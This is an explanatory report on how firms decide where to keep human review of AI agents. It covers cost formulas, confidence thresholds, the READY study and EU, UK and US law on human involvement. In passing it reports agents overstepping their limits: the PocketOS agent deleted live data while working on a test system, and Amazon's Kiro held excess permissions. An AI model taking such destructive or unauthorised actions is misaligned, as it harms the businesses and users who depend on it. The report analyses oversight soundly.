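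Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited in this debate. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI assistant.

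In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's claim that the bot had reduced the number of calls and said that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, said it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and let the workers keep their jobs.

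Poor service explains Klarna's decision better than a lack of human review does, and a misjudged workload explains the bank's decision. Both systems answered customers directly, without an employee approving each answer first. At Klarna, that approval might have improved some answers, but it would have removed much of the speed that made the assistant attractive. Klarna restored easier access to a person, which fits the argument about appeals. At the bank, approving the bot's answers would not have fixed the shortage of people to take calls, and would have required more staff.

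The two cases suggest that a company can reverse its decision more easily if its skilled workers are still there. The bank changed its mind while it still employed the 45 workers, whereas Klarna had to recruit. Neither case shows that workers had lost their skills, but a company that discovers its mistake after several years may find that few people remember how to handle a difficult case.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

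Some researchers go further and oppose building fully autonomous agents at all. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position.

Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the agent is fully autonomous and writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

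This differs from full autonomy in the sense of a workflow that runs without routine human review. A refund agent that pays customers all day unchecked would be no higher than their fourth level if it used only functions its developers had written. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs comes closer to the fifth, even if an engineer reads everything afterwards. Their conclusion therefore doesn't imply that a person should approve every refund.

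The researchers' reasoning is clearest on security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Once an agent can write and run new code, it can create security breaches the developers didn't foresee. The researchers go through 14 values in this way, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that many of the risks grow with autonomy. Some benefits grow too, such as efficiency and help for users, but the researchers find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

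Mitchell and colleagues answer two opposing views. The first is that all AI agents should be treated alike. They reply that distinguishing levels of autonomy makes it possible to single out the dangerous one. The second is that fully autonomous agents could help us understand human intelligence and counterbalance human error, or that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even if somebody builds such a system, people should always keep some control over it.

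Another reply is that the paper shows that risk rises with autonomy but not by how much. A company deciding whether to remove an approval step needs to know how often the agent errs, how much harm each error does and how many of those errors a reviewer would catch. If the reviewer would catch only one in seven, the company gives up little real control by removing the step. The paper also weighs autonomy against human control in general terms, without measuring how well people exercise that control.

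Strict constraints may also provide much of the safety the researchers want. A coding agent in a closed container can write any code without reaching customers' data. Because their definition refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", the researchers might not object to such an agent. The disagreement would then be about whether the constraints hold, and the researchers call for new methods to verify that agents can't override them.

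Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and realised there was no attack. The human check worked, but under conditions that few reviewers of business decisions have. The people involved faced one extraordinary alarm instead of hundreds of routine requests, and they could check it against evidence that didn't come from the faulty system.

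## How do firms decide which steps keep a human?

A company can decide which steps keep a human by comparing the losses a check would prevent with the cost of the check. Companies often lack the numbers for this, so they also use simpler methods, such as sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them, or sending a person only the cases the AI is unsure about. Most of these methods save reviewers' time by leaving some cases unchecked, and they fail when the costly errors are among those cases.

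### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the AI gets a case wrong, *L* the loss from an error, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of one review, including the cost of delay. On average a review prevents a loss of *p* × *L* × *s*, so it pays when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

| Case | Chance of error | Loss per error | Catch rate | Loss prevented per review | Cost of review | Does it pay? |
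|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2% | $200 | 60% | $2.40 | $3 | No |
| Supplier payment | 0.2% | $50,000 | 60% | $60 | $15 | Yes |
| Same payment, weaker reviewer | 0.2% | $50,000 | 13.6% | $13.60 | $15 | No |

The payment is the one worth checking. The refund is ten times as likely to be wrong, but an error in the payment costs 250 times as much.

The 13.6% catch rate comes from paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. A finance employee who checks one large payment may well do better than someone clicking through routine commands. But the check saves more than it costs only if the employee catches more than 15% of the errors, and a company that has never measured its reviewers can't be sure they do. If they don't, the company could drop the check or improve it. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 60% would save another $46 per payment, which could pay for a better screen or a lighter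 workload.

Firms can also use the formula to set a limit for automatic approval. If 2% of refund decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, and each review costs $3, checking a refund saves money on average once the possible loss exceeds $250 (3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6)).

An average error rate can hide cases that are worth reviewing. Suppose the 2% is an average across two groups of refunds: a risky tenth, in which 11% are wrong, and the rest, in which 1% are wrong. Reviewing a $200 refund then saves $13.20 in the risky group and $1.20 in the other. A company that can tell the groups apart should review only the risky one, even though reviewing every refund would lose money.

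The cost and the catch rate also depend on how many cases the company sends to its reviewers. It therefore makes more sense to compare whole review policies, such as reviewing every refund above $250 or only those above $500, than to judge each case separately.

Delay can be a large part of the burden of human review when an agent has to stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with the automated reviewer, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure shows how much more often the agent used to stop, but not how much was lost by waiting.

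To use the formula, a company can estimate the error rate by having someone carefully check a random sample, and the catch rate by planting known errors among real cases. Past losses and time records give rough figures for the other two inputs.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose the finance employee also blocks one correct payment in 50, and each wrongly blocked payment costs $2,500 in late fees and lost discounts. These rejections cost about $50 per review, which reduces the benefit of checking the $50,000 payment from $60 to about $10. The review costs $15, so it is no longer worth doing, even with a 60% catch rate.

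Rare catastrophes are harder to include because the company doesn't know how likely they are. If it has made 10,000 payments without a disaster, the true rate could still be anything from zero to 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). If a disaster would cost $50 million, a reviewer who catches 60% of them would save between nothing and $9,000 per payment on average. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the company.

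A company's own losses may not include the harm its errors do to other people. When an insurer wrongly denies a $350 test, the patient loses $350 and the insurer keeps it, unless the patient appeals. If a reviewer corrects the error, the insurer pays for both the review and the claim. The formula includes the patient's loss only if the insurer chooses to count it.

Firms can't sensibly put a price on some reasons for keeping a human. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have a right to an explanation or to a decision by a person, even if the review costs more than it saves.

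### Limits set before the agent starts

The most common-sense method is to sort actions by risk and reversibility. The company lists everything the agent can do, then asks how much each action could cost, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone could undo it in time. The retailer from earlier might arrive at this list:

| Action | Worst likely loss | Can the retailer undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
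| Look up an order | Very little | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Hide a product on the website | A few hours of sales | Yes, within minutes | No approval, but a supervisor can restore it |
| Refund up to $250 | $250 | Sometimes | No approval, with a sample checked later |
| Refund above $250 | Several thousand dollars | Sometimes | A person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Only until the next payment | A person approves after phoning the supplier |
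| Delete customer records | Years of data | Only from a separate backup | The agent has no access |

The company has to sort actions by what they affect as well as by name. A hurried manager might put editing a record in the first row because it looks trivial and easy to reverse, but a wrong edit to bank details would send the next $50,000 payment to the wrong account. The same action can also be harmless on test data and disastrous on live data, which the PocketOS agent deleted while working on a test system.

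Firms enforce the list with spending and access limits. The payment system can block an agent's refund above $250, and the agent's login can lack permission to delete records. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, one team let its agent reach live systems only through a simplified interface that hid the systems' details. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

Copying the user's permissions is convenient, but it can give the agent too much power, as it did with Amazon's Kiro. A limit on each action can also still allow a large total. An agent that wrongly issues 1,000 refunds of $249 pays out $249,000 without breaking the $250 rule, so the retailer also needs a daily limit.

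Limits take work to maintain, too. Sandboxing confines an agent to a closed environment. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic calls this safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. People under pressure may respond by granting wider access than the task needs.

Having a person approve the plan falls between setting fixed limits and having a person approve each action. It works well for a large, unusual task, where the plan contains real choices. It adds little when the task is issuing refunds, because the plan would be nearly the same every time and the worker would soon stop reading it.

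A plan also offers little protection if it is vague or the agent can depart from it. "Remove duplicate records" could cover deleting a whole database. The software should stop the agent when its next action falls outside the approved steps, and the steps have to be specific enough for the software to check each action against them.

### Choosing cases while the agent runs

Just over half of G2's interviewees described exception-based review. This approach requires a company to decide which cases to flag, what happens to them while they wait, and who handles them if the usual reviewer is away.

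Rules for flagging cases catch only the problems their writers thought of. Customers can also learn the rules. If refunds above $250 take two days and smaller ones take a minute, some people will claim $245 or split one claim into two. A rule that flags too many cases brings back the long queue that reviewing only exceptions was supposed to prevent.

A company can use a confidence threshold to send cases to a person based on the AI's own uncertainty. The agent gives each finished case a confidence score, say 85%, and every case that scores below a chosen level goes to a person. The scores can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as when an agent reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time, provided the cases it gets wrong receive lower scores. If wrong answers score as high as correct ones, the threshold is useless because it can't separate them.

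An automated reviewer, such as the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment. It can save money even with a low catch rate because each check costs so little. If 2% of $200 refunds are paid in error, a five-cent check that catches only 10% of those errors prevents an average loss of 40 cents per refund.

However, an automated reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent, and its catch rate can vary greatly between tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* appears to describe the 128-task test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to BestHub, the automated reviewer let through 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Its 19% catch rate is far below the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, though the test used an earlier version of the reviewer and deliberately difficult tasks.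 A company should measure the catch rate on its own cases before putting either number into the formula.

### Sampling and earned autonomy

Checking a random sample of completed cases can reveal a repeated mistake, but it doesn't prevent the first errors. The sample should include cases in which the agent was confident, since those are never sent to a reviewer under a confidence threshold. The company can also sample expensive cases at a higher rate, as long as it adjusts for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

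Small samples are slow to reveal a rise in errors. If the retailer checks 200 of its 20,000 monthly refunds and 2% are wrong, it will find about four errors. If the error rate then doubles to 4%, the agent will make about 800 mistakes a month. The retailer should find about eight of them, but there is about a one in ten chance that it will find four or fewer and miss the increase that month.

Many companies would like to supervise an agent closely at first and relax supervision if it makes few errors. A manager might approve every refund for a month, let the agent handle those under $50 if fewer than 1% were wrong, and later raise the limit to $250. To make this a rule, the company has to set how many cases to review before relaxing supervision, what error rate is acceptable, and what event would lower the limit again.

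An agent's record can look better than it is if reviewers miss errors. Suppose they review 1,000 refunds and correct two. The error rate appears to be 0.2%, but if reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the agent probably made about 15, a rate of 1.5%. Less attentive reviewers would therefore make the agent look more accurate and lead the firm to give it more autonomy sooner. Firms can avoid this by having some approved cases checked independently.

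A good record with $50 refunds may also be weak evidence of how the agent will handle $900 ones, and the company has to retest the agent if it changes the model or tools. But if it changes only its reliability target or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate from the old results, according to *READY or Not*, a September 2026 study from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

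### How READY searches for the cheapest policy

READY, a method from Scale AI's researchers, is designed to find how much human review an agent needs to meet a set level of reliability. Its main inputs are a workflow, a set of typical cases, the agent's tools and data, a definition of success, the oversight policies the company would consider, and a reliability target. The company also has to supply the cost of human review and the share of cases reviewers get right, either measured or assumed.

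They tested it on one workflow, auditing hospital records. In each of 750 cases, an agent read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence.

The only policy they tested was a confidence threshold. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

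reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

The search works as follows:

1. Each agent answers all 750 cases once, without human help.
2. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
3. On the first half, they try every threshold the agent's confidence scores allow. They keep the one that needs the least review while reaching the target plus a margin of 5 percentage points.
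4. They fix that threshold and apply it to the second half.
5. They calculate a 95% lower bound for reliability on the second half, and the policy passes only if that bound meets the target.

Because the agents have already finished, the researchers can try a new threshold without running them again. They assume every review costs the same, so the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews. They check the threshold on the second half in case it suited the first half by luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it.

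The table gives results for a target of 76%, assuming human reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Accuracy without review comes from the first half of the cases, and the other figures from the second.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to a person | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
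| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 32.5% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 37.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.7% | 38.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.4% | 38.7% | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
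| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 44.0% | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.5% | 49.1% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (did not pass) | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence scores are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. About 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped human review were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

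GLM-5.2's result shows why the second half matters. Its threshold reached the required 81% on the first half with very little review, but reliability on the second half was 76.2%, a shortfall small enough that it could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 would have passed with a larger margin, which would have sent 32% of cases to a person.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence scores, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the requirement. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate those cases from one another. Having few distinct scores can also make a company review more cases than it needs to. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but its nearest usable threshold sent 61.9% of cases to a person and overshot the target by 11 points.

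Even the better confidence scores were weak guides to whether an answer was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Qwen's confidence was higher for the right one about 71% of the time. That was the best result among the 16 systems, and chance would give 50%. When each system kept only the half of its answers it was most confident in, between 16% and 26% of those were still wrong. A company might get a better signal by asking the agent the same question several times and comparing the answers, but that costs more.

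### How far READY's results reach

No people reviewed cases in the test, so the amount of review depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers would get 90% right. If they get only 80% right, nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a person to meet the same target. GPT-5.5's policy passes as long as reviewers get at least 66.1% right, while GPT-5.6 Luna's needs at least 89%. Assuming the same average accuracy for all reviewed cases is probably generous too, since a threshold is supposed to send people the harder cases.

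A 76% target is also modest, given that three systems scored 75.7% with no review at all. Much of the review in the table is needed to provide the safety margin and the statistical proof. At a target of 85%, every system needs a person for more than 90% of cases, which follows largely from the method rather than from the agents' performance. With the 5-point margin, the first half has to reach 90%, which is exactly the accuracy the researchers assume for people.

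Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it worked, sometimes while reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures lowers the systems' accuracy by 4.5 to 13.1 points.

Unlike the cost formula, the target treats all errors alike, so a missed kidney injury counts the same as a false alarm. READY lets a company also limit severe losses, for example by capping the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But with 375 test cases, that average would be based on about four of them, and the researchers recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient when the sample is too small.

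READY is most useful for its procedure. Its percentages come from one hospital task and depend on an assumption about how good the reviewer is, so a retailer shouldn't copy them. It could still apply the same steps to its own refunds and measure how good its reviewers are.

### What companies do in practice

Few published figures show how companies make these choices. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 204 leaders of large American companies what triggers a decision to override an AI output:

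| Trigger | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| The output conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements | 47% |
| Confidence or quality scores fall below limits | 43% |
| People override case by case, without formal criteria | 33% |
| Business judgement differs from the AI's recommendation | 29% |
| The output exceeds predefined risk thresholds | 29% |

The shares add up to 181%, so leaders could evidently choose several answers. Someone has to examine an output, or a rule has to stop it, before anyone can override it, so the list shows why companies reject outputs but not how many they check.

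Low scores are a more common trigger for human review than predefined risk thresholds. That is worrying if the scores are the AI's own confidence, because READY's systems ranked their answers poorly. It would be less worrying if most of these companies use separate quality tests, which KPMG's wording also covers. A confident mistake about a large payment would still pass a score limit, while a risk threshold based on the amount would send it to a human.

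The one-third who override case by case may have good reason to, since an experienced employee can notice something no rule anticipated. But without criteria, two employees can treat the same case differently, and the company can't test whether its approach works. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* surveyed 919 leaders and found that 45% saw the difficulty of defining when agents may act alone as an obstacle. Dynatrace benefits from that finding because it sells software for monitoring such systems, but the finding is consistent with KPMG's.

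Only 26% of KPMG's respondents said the operating costs of their AI systems are fully visible. The rest would struggle to compare the cost of an agent and its reviewers with the cost of employees who do the whole job.

International advice is more orderly. In the consensus that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government bodies from 13 countries made human oversight one of ten principles for managing agents. They accept that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they want humans to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Companies can combine prior approval, live monitoring, batch review and help from AI reviewers, and can relax approvals as an agent proves reliable.

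Under the same principle, developers should build agents that can pause and ask for a decision, and the companies that use them should choose where they pause. When one agent passes work to others, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep the oversight consistent. The participants describe OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, as an example of varied oversight. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

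The principle doesn't set an error rate at which a company may remove an approval, and no single rate would suit both refunds and medical records. Each company has to set its own target, but a third of the leaders in KPMG's survey seem to have none for at least some of their overrides. The most common trigger on KPMG's list is a legal conflict, which a company can't weigh against the cost of a review. If the law requires a person to take part in a decision, the company can use the formula to help design the check, but not to decide whether to have one.

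## When does the law require a human?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US requires a person to approve everything an AI system does. The rules on human involvement apply mainly to decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan, dismissing an employee or denying medical treatment. Some require a person to take part before the decision, while others only let the individual demand a human review afterwards. Small refunds and ordinary software releases mostly fall outside these rules, though the company can still be liable for the harm they cause. As of December 2026, the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act and California's new law on dismissals don't apply yet.

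### Article 22 of the GDPR

The broadest rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*.

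According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, the rule applies only when there is a decision about an individual, automated processing alone produces it, and its effect is serious enough. Refusing someone credit clearly qualifies. A dispute over a $140 coffee grinder would usually be too minor, although a customer could argue that refusing a refund the law entitles them to has a legal effect.

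Most disputes are about the word "solely". In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. Read literally, that would let a company escape the rule by having an employee click a button. But under guidance that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A worker who approves 300 proposals a day in two seconds each would almost certainly fail that test.

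A company may still let a system decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

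Article 22 therefore requires a person to take part in every decision unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the system can refuse a thousand applicants, and a person reviews only the cases of those who object. This review protects few people if most applicants accept the refusal, as Cigna expected its patients to do.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said it made no decisions. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the details secret.

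SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the lender to refuse the loan in almost every case.

The judges worried that applicants would have nobody to question about the score that decided their application. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, because it refused nobody, and the lender couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

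The judgment makes it risky for companies to rely on a nominal human decision-maker. If a bank employee signs every refusal but has never approved anyone with a score below the cutoff, the score would still count as an automated decision, because the test is how much the outcome depends on the score.

However, the court didn't define "strongly". As with Claude Code's approval rate, frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that the employee isn't thinking. It is also less certain how the judgment applies when a bank calculates its own scores. The bank could argue that there is no gap to close, since one company holds both the score and the explanation. An applicant could reply that the court also adopted a broad definition of "decision", which doesn't depend on how many companies take part. A cautious bank would record what its employees looked at and when they overruled the score.

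### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, dismissal, and pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary refund agents and coding agents aren't on the list.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

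- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, but the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that a warning alone may not help much.

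Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so for some systems it may be enough to have a supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company that uses a high-risk system to decide about individuals also has to comply with Article 22, so the ability to stop the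 system doesn't replace the human decision or the right to human intervention.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Oversight duties apply from |
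|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Credit scoring, recruitment, dismissal | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus didn't rewrite Articles 14 and 26, but it kept an exemption for older systems. A credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service in November 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, while a new one put into service two months later must comply. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, because companies often replace the underlying model, and regulators may treat that as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

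The European Union also softened an existing duty. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, a requirement that is easier to satisfy with a short course.

### Britain loosens its rule while California adds one

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The official text, *Automated individual decision-making*, applies them to significant decisions. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so clicking to approve it without reading anything still wouldn't count as meaningful.

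The main change is that a company using ordinary personal data no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let a system make a significant decision alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data. The change should matter most in areas such as recruitment, where a company would have struggled to show that rejecting someone automatically was necessary for a contract. An employer can now let a system reject applicants, with a person stepping in for those who object.

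California has moved in the opposite direction for dismissals. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its final text. Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

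The definition of an automated decision system includes tools that only produce a score or recommendation. Productivity scores and attendance analytics could qualify, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The employer also has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result, and give the name or details of a contact person.

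The law is weakest on corroboration, because it lets a reviewer confirm a system's recommendation using the same records the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded 30% fewer items than her colleagues' scanners did. If the scanner was faulty, a reviewer who checks the same records will find the same 30% gap. A supervisor who saw her working could explain the discrepancy, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to ask one. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", but lawmakers removed that phrase.

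They made other concessions too. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The new law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, which the earlier bill covered, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

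The penalty is only $500 per violation, but the law makes violations easier to prove. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers probably won't know what evidence is enough until the courts decide.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more strictly. Under its rules, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use automated technology to make significant decisions without such a person have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will generally have to offer people a way to opt out or to appeal to a human.

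### Health, finance and other US rules

Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas also restrict automated employment decisions, according to the National Law Review. But the rules in force in Illinois and New York City deal with discrimination, notices and audits, and an employer can comply without having a person check each decision.

Some health rules require much more. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary for a health insurer, and that person must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would not satisfy these rules, because they specify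 what the reviewer must do.

State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans. California has also passed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

In finance, the human role the law requires varies by activity. US federal law requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit but doesn't require a person to make the decision. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have staff monitor trading in real time and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. This is human-on-the-loop oversight, since most of these trades happen too fast for a person to approve them first.

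### When no rule requires review

A company that may lawfully skip human review is still responsible for the result. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But it also linked to a page on the airline's website stating that customers couldn't claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

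In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another.

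The tribunal didn't require Air Canada to have a person approve the chatbot's answers. The airline could have met its duty by testing the chatbot against its fare policy or by having it quote the relevant page. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how negligence law can apply to an AI system without special legislation.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to check its AI's answers, but the strength of that reason depends on how many people claim. If the chatbot gave 1,000 customers the same wrong answer and each lost C$650, their losses would total C$650,000. If only 20 of them sued and won, the airline would pay C$13,000 in damages, and a C$50,000 review would look like a waste of money.

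### A loan, a dismissal and a software release

| Workflow | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | A person takes part in the decision, or an exception applies and the applicant can usually obtain human intervention | A system may decide alone on ordinary data, but the applicant can obtain human intervention | No federal requirement for a person; the lender must give reasons |
| Dismissal | Same rule as for loans; for platform workers, a person must decide | Same rule as for loans, as well as employment law | In California from July 2027, a person must corroborate a decision based primarily on AI |
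| Software release | No general requirement | No general requirement | No general requirement |

Suppose a German bank's AI system automatically refuses an application for a €10,000 loan. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that automation is necessary, not just cheaper. The applicant could then ask for a person to review the refusal. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, go further by giving the applicant a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. A lender can't avoid this duty by adding someone to sign the refusals. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the bank to have trained people overseeing the system, unless the system is exempt.

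Suppose an employer wants to dismiss the warehouse worker with the faulty scanner. In the EU, the employer would struggle to justify leaving the decision entirely to a system, since a manager could easily look into one case. If she worked through a delivery app instead, the EU's directive on platform work would require a human to make any decision to end her contract or suspend her account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write that into national law. In Britain, data protection law might allow an automated dismissal followed by human review, but an employee with protection against unfair dismissal could still challenge the employer's procedure. In California, the employer doesn't yet have to follow SB 947.

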